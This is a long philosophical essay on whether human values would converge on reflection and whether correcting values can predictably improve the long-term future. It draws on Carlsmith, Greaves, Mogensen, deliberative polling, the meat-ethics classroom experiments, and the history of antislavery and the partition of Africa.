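Carlsmith uses "extremely non-convergent reflection" to mean that if two people's desires and moral convictions differ slightly now, the values they would endorse after reflection will differ at least somewhat too. This claim is easy to confuse with value fragility, which concerns what happens when agents pursue slightly different values very hard, but either could be true without the other.

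Suppose Ann and Ben start with slightly different values but would reach exactly the same view after reflection. Even if value fragility is true, it gives neither of them a reason to fear the other's ideal future. Now suppose reflection leaves them with slightly different weights on the same ten goods. Each may lose only about 1% under the other's plan. Small differences between people today lead to futures that one of them would find nearly worthless only if reflection fails to bring their values together and value fragility is true. Someone who gives each of these claims a 50% chance, and thinks they are independent, should give the combination 25%.

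Carlsmith calls the idea that humans would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why artificial minds might not. Someone with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and events expose the error. Nothing similar exposes wrong values, so a mind with conflicting aims could resolve the conflicts in many different ways and end up consistent each time. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to people, who also start with conflicting aims.

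He adds that two people can have values of exactly the same kind and still want different things. If Bob cares only about Bob and Sally only about Sally, clear thinking won't make them want the same future.

### Choosing how to reflect

People also have to decide how to reflect, and different methods may give different answers. Forethought refers to Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), which argues this at length.

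Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which it likens to happiness and to abstract jazz. It says the patterns probably aren't conscious. The present Carlsmith would prefer a field of happy puppies. He knows that he would agree with the being if he went through the process that created it, but he would also agree with anyone who successfully brainwashed him.

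A more ordinary case is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without making any false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether proper reflection includes reading it. Before reading it, they see the book as a way of losing their values, but afterwards they will think it showed them that their old values were mistaken.

Carlsmith considers three ways of settling which process counts.

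- The process could be the same for everyone, such as giving each person all the facts. But if the facts Maria has now can't tell her how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, more facts may not tell her either. The order in which she learns them could also change where she ends up.
- It could be whichever process the person now prefers. But people are often torn about this too, and the rule would make it impossible to be mistaken about how to reflect.
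- It could be the process that people would choose if they were already idealised. This is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system, and a thorough brainwashing would pass the test.

He doesn't think this makes reflection worthless. The plausible versions of himself would almost unanimously reject some values, such as wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. Where they disagree, he proposes to treat them as advisers and make the choice himself. On this view, some changes in values are decisions rather than discoveries, so it is less clear what it would mean to call them corrections.

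Even if reflection gave people a clear answer about their values, they might not act on it. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. The buyer may suspect that after countless years of reflection they would no longer think their partner's interests mattered more than anyone else's, and would spend the money differently. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. Advanced AI could let each person reflect far more than a lifetime allows, and might remove many factual mistakes and reasoning errors. But people may tell their AI advisers to share their outlook, much as politicians already choose advisers who share theirs.

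### Realism and antirealism

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If so, careful thinkers might find the same truths, as mathematicians do, though those truths could be far from what people want. Forethought agrees that convergence is more likely if realism is true, but expects the correct moral view to strike most people as very strange.

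Even if people could discover the moral truth, they might not act on it, for one of two reasons. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. In that case, people who like their lives as they are may prefer not to find out which acts are wrong, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Others think someone can believe an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. In that case, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before, just as many people already believe they ought to give more to charity than they do.

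Antirealists deny that such independent truths exist. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, according to which what is better depends on people's own attitudes. Academic philosophers often class this as a weak form of realism. If "better" just means "what I now prefer", people with different preferences have no common answer to converge on. If it means "what I would prefer after idealisation", they might agree, but only if their ways of idealising produce the same preferences. Someone who claims that one way of idealising is objectively correct is reintroducing the kind of truth subjectivists set out to avoid.

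Without an objectively correct method, many details of both the values and the procedure remain open. Two classical utilitarians might disagree about which pleasures are best, or about what sort of brain produces the most pleasure from a given amount of energy. People who value several goods also need an exact formula for trading them off. One open question about the procedure is how far someone will let an argument move them from their original views. Suppose 20 such questions matter, and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. Their chance of agreeing on all 20 is about 12%. If the chance for each is 99%, it rises to about 82%. Whether they need to agree on all 20 depends on how fragile value is, meaning how much is lost over a single disagreement.

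On a strong form of moral realism, reflection could create the desire to do good in people who began without it, which would answer the worry about motivation. One version of this argument starts from pain. It is hard to imagine being in agony without believing it, or believing it and being wrong. If goodness is a quality of experience that people notice just as directly, anyone who has a very good experience will tend to believe that it is good, whatever they thought before. Beings with quite different starting points could reach the same values this way. But the argument assumes much more than the existence of moral truths, and it may fail for the experiences that matter most. If the best ones are available only to minds very unlike ours, people can't learn how good they are by having them, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be human.

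Forethought concludes that if agreement has to be very precise, convergence is likely to be either broad, extending beyond humans, or almost absent. Shared human nature seems too weak to produce such precise agreement, while a force strong enough to produce it, such as the evident goodness of an experience, would probably work on other kinds of mind too. This conflicts with the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. If rough agreement is enough, however, common biology and upbringing might provide it for humans alone.

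### The convergence dilemma

If reflection does lead people to the same values, later thinkers would have made today's correction anyway. A correction that brings a better value forward by 30 years, in a civilisation that lasts another 10,000 years, has a contingency of only 0.003.

Reaching a moral conclusion sooner can still matter a great deal, as it did with abolition. People slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. If everyone would eventually conclude that this is wrong and stop, a campaign that made this happen a decade sooner would spare some 700 billion animals. But this benefit grows only with the number of years saved and does not extend over the whole future.

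In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) argued against trying to change society's long-term values, for instance by making people care more about animals, in order to influence how society eventually uses its resources. He thought it "far-fetched" that anyone could do this, but his main claim was that it would not be particularly desirable even if they could. Someone who expects values to converge can agree with him about the distant future and still support animal advocacy for the sake of animals alive in the meantime.

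Convergence also helps only if people reflect before making choices they can't undo. An early lock-in could prevent that reflection, and so could an idea that wins over nearly everyone who considers it and discourages them from reconsidering. If reflection would lead people to the right values, the small correction most likely to have lasting effects is one that makes them more willing to reflect or slower to make irreversible choices.

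Now suppose that reflection would not lead Maria and Tom to the same values. If Maria persuades Tom's children to stop discounting distant strangers, the change might never be reversed, and its effects could last as long as people do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* lists, as one reason for advocacy, that a fairly small amount of concern for suffering might achieve a lot. But it is uncertain whether Maria has corrected anything, because the change is an improvement by her values and a loss by the values Tom would hold after his most careful thought. If no further standard exists, Tom has as much reason to win the children back as she had to persuade them. Their efforts may largely cancel out, when both could have spent the time on something they agree about.

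Some readers of Forethought replied that after reflection they would want other people's wishes to be satisfied as well as their own. If everyone came to want this, the disagreement would matter less. Forethought doubts that anybody can count on it, because reflection may leave people almost unrecognisable. It compares people who are confident of it to a six-year-old who is sure that a classmate will be their best friend for ever.

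The dilemma need not have the same answer for every value. Nearly everyone might come to reject cruelty for its own sake, but never agree on exactly how much a distant stranger's interests should count. People's views on cruelty could then be corrected by a shared standard, though the correction would probably happen anyway. A change in how much they value strangers might last, but there would be no agreed standard for making it. The exceptions are values that people would reject on reflection but will never reflect on.

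Forethought recommends that people who don't know whether reflection converges act mainly on the assumption that it does. If it doesn't, a person who holds a billionth of all power might spend a lifetime increasing that share a hundredfold. On Forethought's figures, this would raise the value of the future, by that person's standards, to about a millionth of what it would be if they controlled everything. If reflection does converge, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and reaching a future 10% as good as the best one, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds a millionth of the best possible value. Forethought thinks a dedicated person can do better. But the calculation treats a millionth of what one person would value as equal to a millionth of what everyone would value on reflection, and someone confident in their own values has no obvious reason to accept that.

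## Revising values through group deliberation

Maria and Tom revised their opinions alone, so neither had to answer the other. Discussion might change values in ways that private thought does not. Suppose the members of the mutual society meet before they vote on whether their trust should help every child in the town.

One member reminds the others that last winter they all approved a grant for a boy whose father had let his membership lapse. Nobody had noticed until then that if membership is what matters, they were wrong to pay. A woman from outside the society describes what happened after the trustees turned down her daughter. Members who want to keep the old wording then have to defend it to her and others who disagree. "They're our children" may be reason enough at home, but it gives her no reason to accept the rule.

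Any of this might change what the members care about, but a vote for the amendment wouldn't prove that it had. Some members may have voted for it because the chairman promised them a new bowling green. Their values haven't changed, and they will want the two words back if the green is never built. Others may have copied their neighbours' raised hands or been won over by a charming speaker. Conformity and charm can change what people value, but they work equally well for bad proposals, so any improvement they bring about is luck. The same speaker might have persuaded the same members to exclude girls.

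The woman's story is harder to classify. The members learn something from it about the effects of their rule, but a vivid account of one child can also make them forget the other 2,999.

### Agreement without correction

Some philosophers treat growing moral agreement as evidence that argument works. Michael Smith pointed out that people once disagreed as stubbornly about slavery and women's rights as they now do about other questions, and that moral argument helped settle those disputes. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths. Michael Huemer has said more bluntly that people abolished slavery because it was unjust.

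In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan grants for the sake of argument that agreement has grown, but argues that this supports Smith only if people changed their minds because the arguments were good. They might instead have responded to a speaker's skill or looks. In one experiment he cites, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer if it came from an attractive woman. People can also be in a poor position to object. When a state occupies new territory, the inhabitants may lose the schools and institutions that sustained their moral outlook, and their grandchildren may agree with the majority because they have never heard the alternative.

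People in a group may also change their views because they fear standing out. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. Their estimates of the movement varied widely at first, but converged once they had to announce them in a group. Hassan suggests that people were afraid of looking foolish. That may not be the whole explanation, since Sherif found that people tended to keep to the group's estimate when he later tested them alone. So a new opinion that someone holds privately and for a long time may still have come from conforming.

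### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

What people say about a moral question is weak evidence of what they will do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, therefore looked at what students bought for lunch. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because earlier research had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating about as much of it.

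The experiment's results cover 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some read an article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms, and discussed it for 50 minutes. The rest did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

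The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from 495 students who had paid with their student cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), all 730 students discussed meat, and half of them also watched an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. This time the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, whom they compared with 226 others who weren't taking the classes.

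| Experiment and group | Purchases with meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2020, discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2021, not in the classes | 52% | 53% |
| 2021, discussed meat, no film | 50% | 47% |
| 2021, discussed meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |

In the first experiment, meat purchases fell because many students cut back a little. Among those with enough receipts to judge, only one seemed to have become a vegetarian. The effect lasted at least several weeks, and there were no receipts after that.

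It is less clear that the argument itself caused the change. All the teachers who led the meat discussions in the first experiment were vegetarians, so students may have been following their example. The second experiment makes this less likely, because most of its teachers ate meat and their students cut back by about as much. The film is a stronger alternative explanation. Students who only read and talked changed their opinions at least as much as those who saw it, but the evidence that they changed what they bought is thin. The fall from 50% to 47% could easily be due to chance, and the fall across purchases of every size, from 30% to 25%, was only just statistically significant.

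There were also signs of conformity. At the end of each class in the second experiment, the teacher left the room and students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39% pledged, but the share ranged from 5% to 79% across groups that had all read the same article. One teacher reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

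If students had cut back because the argument convinced them, those who thought eating meat was wrong should have bought much less of it. In the first experiment, opinion and purchases had a correlation of only −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in what students bought. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that argument, emotion and social influence may all have played a part, but their design can't separate them. Opinions can also change without affecting behaviour. In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) tested a 20-minute documentary in three randomized experiments and found that even very large changes in what people intended to eat did not change what they ate.

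Reading a moral argument doesn't always move people towards its conclusion, either. In the 2020 experiment, students who had read Singer's case against spending money on luxuries were slightly less willing to give up luxuries than students who had read about meat.

How long such effects last is uncertain. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' purchases but returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. However, a later analysis of more than 100,000 meals found that students who had learned about meat and climate change ate 5.6 percentage points less meat, with no sign of a reversal over three years.

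None of these experiments measured fundamental values. One student may have already cared about animal suffering and only learned from Rachels how factory farms work. Another may have known about the farms and decided for the first time that the suffering mattered. Both would agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and both might order a meatless meal. Researchers could tell them apart by describing a fixed amount of animal suffering and asking how much human enjoyment would justify it, since only the second student's answer should have changed.

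### Deliberative polling

A deliberative poll tries to give people both sides of an issue, whereas the classes at Riverside heard mainly one, at least in their reading. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organisers then repeat the survey.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes "America in One Room", the best-known American case of group deliberation. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 stayed at home and answered the same questions as the participants.

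Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals, and on 20 of these they ended up significantly closer together. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for protecting people who had entered the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats moved by as much as 40 points against some of the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed. (Agreement wasn't universal. On expanding oil and gas production, for example, the parties finished no closer than they had started.)

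The design guards against some kinds of conformity. Participants didn't have to vote or raise a hand, they gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, and over 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Mixing the parties probably also mattered. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people who discuss politics with allies tend to become more extreme, because they hear mostly one side's arguments and compare themselves with people who share their views. The same voters might have moved further apart if Fishkin and colleagues had grouped them by party.

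Information alone doesn't seem to explain the changes. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the briefing material changed their opinions little or not at all. Fishkin and colleagues think discussion helps because people who expect to justify their opinions try harder to be accurate. Stanford News (2021) reported a different explanation, that attitudes shifted as participants learned how a policy would affect other people in the room. Both are plausible, but everyone in Dallas took part in the whole weekend, so the results can't show how much each effect contributed.

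Most of the change disappeared within a year. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average fell from 4.14 to 3.87 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.05 ten months later. After allowing for changes in the control group, the researchers found no clear lasting effect.

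Just before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, and the control group by only 4. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening", since participants were following the campaign more closely and were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. But the control group had started out less educated and 0.33 points more conservative on the policy score, a larger gap than the participants' average movement over the weekend. Participants still supported Biden more than Fishkin and colleagues predicted from their characteristics before the event, mainly those with middling policy scores. So the weekend may have had some effect on voting, though probably much less than 24 points.

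This experiment recorded opinions about policies, feelings about the parties and choices between candidates. Like the meat experiments, it did not measure fundamental values. A Republican might support admitting more refugees after learning how officials screen them, while still caring about the same things as before. Most opinions drifted back, which suggests that the change was not very deep, although people can also return to old opinions because the people around them still hold those opinions.

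### The order of the cases

People with years of practice might reason better than students and voters. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers on well-known cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the trolley's path.

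Many philosophers use the doctrine of double effect to explain why pushing seems worse than switching. The doctrine says that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Among philosophers who read the switching case first, 54% rated the two acts as equivalent, and 62% later endorsed the doctrine. Those who read the pushing case first were more likely to rate the acts as equivalent and less likely to endorse the doctrine. The philosophers seem to have adjusted their principles to fit judgements that depended partly on the order of the cases. Non-philosophers showed order effects of a similar size.

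Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case before answering, but the order of the cases had just as much effect on their judgments. So did the wording of a second problem, about a disease that threatens 600 people, where "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed the finding about philosophers.

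These experiments come closer to measuring fundamental values, because a principle about harming people as a means is a rule for weighing things that matter for their own sake. But they show changes only within a single sitting, caused by something nobody would call a reason. They count against the hope that reflective equilibrium will end in the same place wherever it starts.

A group might do better than an individual, but only if its members are introduced to the question in different ways. If half of them hear the switching case first and half hear the pushing case first, comparing their judgments could reveal the effect of order. If everyone hears the same presentation, they will all lean the same way, and their agreement will make the conclusion look more secure than it is.

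### The long reflection

Fifty minutes or a weekend is little time to rethink what matters. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity eventually take as long as it needs. It would first reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low, and then begin what he and MacAskill call the long reflection, a period of perhaps centuries for working out what kind of future would be best. People could otherwise live normally during this period, as long as nobody did anything that would settle the long-run future. Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before they take each irreversible step, but he doesn't require unanimity or a finished theory.

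The order of the stages matters because waiting loses little only if the risk of extinction is low in the meantime. If civilisation could last ten million years, a thousand years of reflection would use up one ten-thousandth of that time, so even a tiny improvement in how people spent the rest would justify the delay. But with a 1% risk of extinction each century, humanity would have roughly a 10% chance of dying out before the reflection ended.

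The proposal also needs everybody to wait, because one group could spoil it by settling other star systems while the rest were still talking. Suppose 100 groups could do this, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none does is 37% after ten years and about 0.005% after a hundred. Something would have to hold them back, which raises Hanson's worry again about an authority that nobody could later remove.

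One reply is that even a tolerant society may have to restrain people who would destroy tolerance, and that this restraint could be limited to a short list of irreversible acts. The Antarctic Treaty has frozen territorial claims since 1961 without a world government, but no country has had much to gain by breaking it. A treaty that weak would probably fail with galaxies at stake, so Hanson's objection seems to me the most serious one.

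A long public discussion might also reward people for saying what others want to hear. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, and each of 101 people has a 60% chance of finding it alone. If they think independently and then vote, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If everyone copies the first person to speak, they will all agree but be right only 60% of the time. Over several centuries, people who disagreed with the prevailing view might also lose the jobs and platforms they could have used to challenge it.

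Confidential voting would help, as it did in Dallas. Keeping some groups apart would also help, since agreement between groups that had never met would be better evidence than agreement within one group. MacAskill hopes for a world of societies that try out different ways of living, with people free to move between them. But migrants may choose a society for its wages or weather, and the values that spread would then be those of comfortable places, which aren't necessarily the best values.

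The rules of the discussion also favor some outcomes over others. Somebody has to decide who takes part, who speaks for animals and future people, which acts count as irreversible, and whether participants may edit their own beliefs. The mutual society has the same problem on a small scale. If only members vote on whether to help other people's children, the parents of 3,000 children have no say, but if the whole town votes, the result is almost certain before anyone speaks. Someone who believes that God has already revealed the truth may also worry that centuries of open debate would lead people away from it.

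Defenders can reply that having no procedure also favours the values of whoever acts first. They can also propose letting participants amend the rules as they learn more. This makes an early mistake less harmful, but participants still need a rule about who may amend the rules, and that rule will favour somebody too. A more realistic aim is a procedure that people with very different values would each prefer to a race to act first.

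### What the experiments leave open

The access premise is only that some process *can* correct a fundamental value, so one clear case would be enough. The meat experiments show that reading and discussion, sometimes with a film, can change moral behaviour for weeks and perhaps years. They aren't a clear case, because better information, sympathy or the wish to fit in could have produced the same results. There is also anecdotal evidence, such as the primatologist Jane Goodall's statement that she gave up meat after reading Singer's *Animal Liberation*. But people's accounts of why they changed are not always reliable, and even an accurate one may describe a change in beliefs about farms rather than in fundamental values.

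The lack of direct evidence isn't strong evidence against the premise, since nobody in these experiments deliberated for longer than a weekend. Professional ethicists have deliberated for much longer, and Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that they behaved no better than other professors on a wide range of measures, including charitable giving and returning library books. This is discouraging, but these are measures of conduct, and the ethicists may have changed their values without living up to them.

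A better experiment would randomly assign people to different discussions and ask them privately, some years later, how they would weigh one good against another when the facts are fixed. Some participants would hear a bad argument instead of a good one, from an equally likeable teacher. If the bad argument changed as many minds as the good one, the discussion would have changed people's values, but there would be no reason to think it had corrected them.

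## Whether the effects can be predicted

Suppose a discussion leads the members of the mutual society to value the welfare of every child in the town, and they amend the charter for that reason. They can guess fairly well what will happen in the next few years: the trustees will spend less on members' children and more on the other 3,000. Guessing a century ahead is much harder, because if striking out two words can change the course of a century, so can many other small events, including ones that nobody notices. The more sensitive the future is to small causes, the more a correction could achieve, but the harder its effects are to predict.

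### Sensitivity with and without a known direction

Some small changes push events in a predictable direction, however large the effects become. Giving later people more weight is an example. Suppose an agent scores each option as *P* + *wF*, where *P* is the benefit to people alive now, *F* is the benefit the agent expects for later people, and *w* is the weight it gives them. It chooses option *a* at a weight of *w*, and option *b* at a higher weight, *w′*. Then:

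1. *P*(*a*) + *wF*(*a*) ≥ *P*(*b*) + *wF*(*b*), because *a* is the best option at the lower weight.
2. *P*(*b*) + *w′F*(*b*) ≥ *P*(*a*) + *w′F*(*a*), because *b* is the best option at the higher weight.
3. Adding these and cancelling gives (*w′* − *w*)(*F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*)) ≥ 0, so *F*(*b*) is at least as large as *F*(*a*).

So a higher weight never leads the agent to choose something it expects to be worse for later people. But its expectations may be wrong, and the proof assumes that its options stay the same. If a government starts to care more about the future and taxes carbon heavily, voters may replace it with one that repeals every climate law.

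In a chaotic system, even someone who knows the rules exactly may be unable to predict the size or direction of an effect. One example is a system that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. The table shows what happens to two numbers that start one millionth apart.

| Step | Starting from 0.300000 | Starting from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
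| 23 | 0.400 | 0.789 |
| 24 | 0.800 | 0.577 |

At step 23, the tiny increase makes the result 0.39 higher, and at step 24 it makes the result 0.22 lower. Someone who knew the starting number to only three decimal places could not have predicted either effect.

Values differ from most small causes because people keep acting on them, which makes their effects more predictable than those of a chance event. A novice who can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. Similarly, trustees who care about every child will stop paying for a school that turns out to harm its pupils, but only if they can see the harm and do something about it.

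### Effects that cancel in expectation

Lenman's *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000) uses this kind of unpredictability to argue against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), Lenman argues that acts that affect who is born have enormous and untraceable consequences, and that many seemingly trivial acts help bring such acts about. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean".

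*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a priest's story about a colleague, Johann Kühberger, who said he had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, even the timing of Kühberger's conception helped make the Nazi state possible. The charter vote could have distant effects in the same way. If it makes the meeting end ten minutes late, some members will conceive different children than they otherwise would have, and everything those children do will be partly a result of the vote.

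In *Cluelessness*, Greaves accepts that such effects don't fade over time and are unlikely to actually cancel out. Suppose a kind act does 1 unit of good and also causes 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1. Those effects will typically add up to about 80 either way, so the chance that the act does more good than harm is only 50.4%. But their *expected* total is zero, so the act's expected value is still 1. Helping an old lady across the road could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that refusing to help her would. Greaves calls these simple cases and thinks they are no obstacle to choosing well.

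This answer relies on a principle of indifference, the idea that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities they have no reason to distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, and careless uses of it lead to contradictions. For example, someone about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf would give red a probability of a half if they divided the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they listed ten colours. Greaves replies that these contradictions show only that the principle needs limits, since people rely on something like it when they toss a coin or interpret a medical trial.

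*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple cases and harder ones fails, and that the problem is worse than she thinks. An online reply to Lenman, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, defends consequentialism by arguing that what fundamentally matters doesn't depend on whether anyone can reliably track it. Even if this defense succeeds, it doesn't help the members decide how to vote.

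### Conflicting reasons

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a more serious threat in what she calls complex cases. In these, people have some reason to expect one act to have better long-run effects than another, some reason to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The standard estimate of its benefits counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving those children also affects the size of the population, and the effects of this on other people, good or bad, may be larger than the benefit to the children. Foreign donations might also discourage governments from providing health care. There are serious arguments on both sides, but they aren't symmetrical, so a principle of indifference doesn't justify treating good and bad overall effects as equally likely.

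Greaves points out that people choosing a career or deciding whether to have children face conflicting reasons, as donors do, yet most manage to decide. She suggests that either donors worry too much about cluelessness, or the worry doesn't really come from conflicting reasons.

### Antislavery and the partition of Africa

The campaign against slavery shows how a change in values can contribute to something its supporters never intended. A century after the abolitionists' committee first met in London, European governments were dividing up Africa and citing the suppression of slavery as one of their reasons. At the Brussels Conference of 1889–90, delegates from 17 states agreed on a treaty against the African slave trade. Its first article recommended colonial administrations, fortified stations, railways and military expeditions as ways to stop the trade in the interior. The conference also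 allowed its host, King Leopold II of Belgium, to charge import duties in the Congo Free State, which he ruled as a personal possession. His agents forced Congolese people to collect rubber, and killed or mutilated many who resisted or failed to deliver enough.

Antislavery was probably not the main cause of the partition. The powers had already agreed on rules for claiming African coasts at Berlin in 1884–85, and they wanted trade, land and an advantage over one another. But a respectable reason can make a conquest easier to defend. Colonial governments did suppress slave raiding in many places, though they often introduced forced labour of their own. The Congo Reform Association also used antislavery against Leopold, condemning his rule from 1904 as a new kind of slavery, and in 1908 the Belgian state took the Congo from him. There is no agreed way to weigh these effects against one another.

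This makes it a complex case. A storm that delayed an abolitionist's coach in 1787 was as likely to prevent some later disaster as to cause one. But the harm from occupying Africa came partly through opposition to slavery itself, and there is no equally plausible story in which governments that didn't care about slavery occupied Africa in the name of ending it.

Abolitionists had some warning that their cause might lead to more colonies. In 1787 several of them backed a settlement of free Black people from London in Sierra Leone, which became a British colony in 1808. But they could hardly have foreseen that abolition would help to justify the conquest of most of Africa. This does not make abolition a mistake, because it freed the enslaved people in British colonies, as its supporters could foresee, and the partition of Africa might have been no gentler without it.

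The charter amendment would have a similar mixture of effects. Its effects on who meets whom and when are a simple case, and its effects on the next few years of grants have a fairly clear direction. But its effects a century from now depend on how other people respond. Richer families might move to the town for the grants and drive up rents, or the trust's example might persuade ten other societies to open theirs. These long-run effects make correcting values a complex case, and they are also why the correction seems so important.

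### The break-even chance

A short calculation shows how confident someone needs to be that a correction will help. Suppose it has a chance *q* of producing a gain *G*, and otherwise produces a loss *L*. Its expected value is *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which is positive only if

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

*q* has to be more than 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and more than 91% if the loss is ten times the gain.

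Ignoring the cost of trying, multiplying both the possible gain and the possible loss by a million doesn't change the break-even chance of success, so amplification alone is no reason to attempt a correction. It does make the cost of trying matter less. If a campaign costs 10 units whatever happens, the break-even chance rises from 50% to 55% when the stakes are 100 units either way, but only to 50.0005% when they are a million.

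A very small chance of success would be enough to justify changing values if the possible gain grew while the possible loss stayed small. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, objects that expected-value reasoning treats a 0.0001% chance of a benefit lasting a trillion years as equivalent to a million years of that benefit. But when values change, the possible gain and loss are likely to grow together, because the wrong values could presumably do harm for as long as the right ones could do good.

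### When the chance is only a range

The members may be unable to settle on a single figure for *q* and may say only that it is between 40% and 60%. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it with a set of probability functions, each of which fits the evidence.

| Gain | Loss | Break-even chance | Expected value at 40% | Expected value at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | −20 | +20 |
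| 100 | 1,000 | 91% | −560 | −340 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | +340 | +560 |

The range makes no difference in the last two rows, where the correction is clearly bad or clearly good. It matters only if it includes the break-even chance. In this example, that happens when neither stake is more than one and a half times the other. When the stakes are equal, the answer depends on which decision rule the members follow.

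- Under the maximality rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. The members may amend the charter or leave it alone.
- Under a stricter rule that Greaves considers, an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any of the functions. Both options are then impermissible.
- Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising explanation of the discomfort people feel in such cases.
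- Under a cautious rule, people choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. The members should leave the charter alone, since 0 is better than −20. Mogensen thinks that rationality may permit this much pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

None of these rules requires the members to make the correction. A member who sets *q* at exactly 50% would vote for the correction if it came with a bowling green worth 1 unit. Under the maximality rule, the bowling green only moves the range to between −19 and +21, so the members may still vote either way.

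Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a donor choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. But either gift might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and Mogensen cites an estimate that reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Under the maximality rule, the donor need not prefer the malaria charity if the evidence allows even one probability function on which Make-A-Wish does more good.

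Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the evidence is this ambiguous, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right. He is also sceptical about projects aimed directly at the far future, because nobody can observe whether they have worked. Nobody can observe whether an attempt to improve the values of later centuries has worked, either.

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects to the maximality rule on the grounds that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, and that the rule's result can depend on where someone happens to draw it. Suppose the gain is 140 and the loss is 100, so the break-even chance is 41.7%. If the range of plausible probabilities is 40% to 60%, the expected value is between −4 and +44, and the members may refuse. If the range starts at 42% instead, they have to accept.

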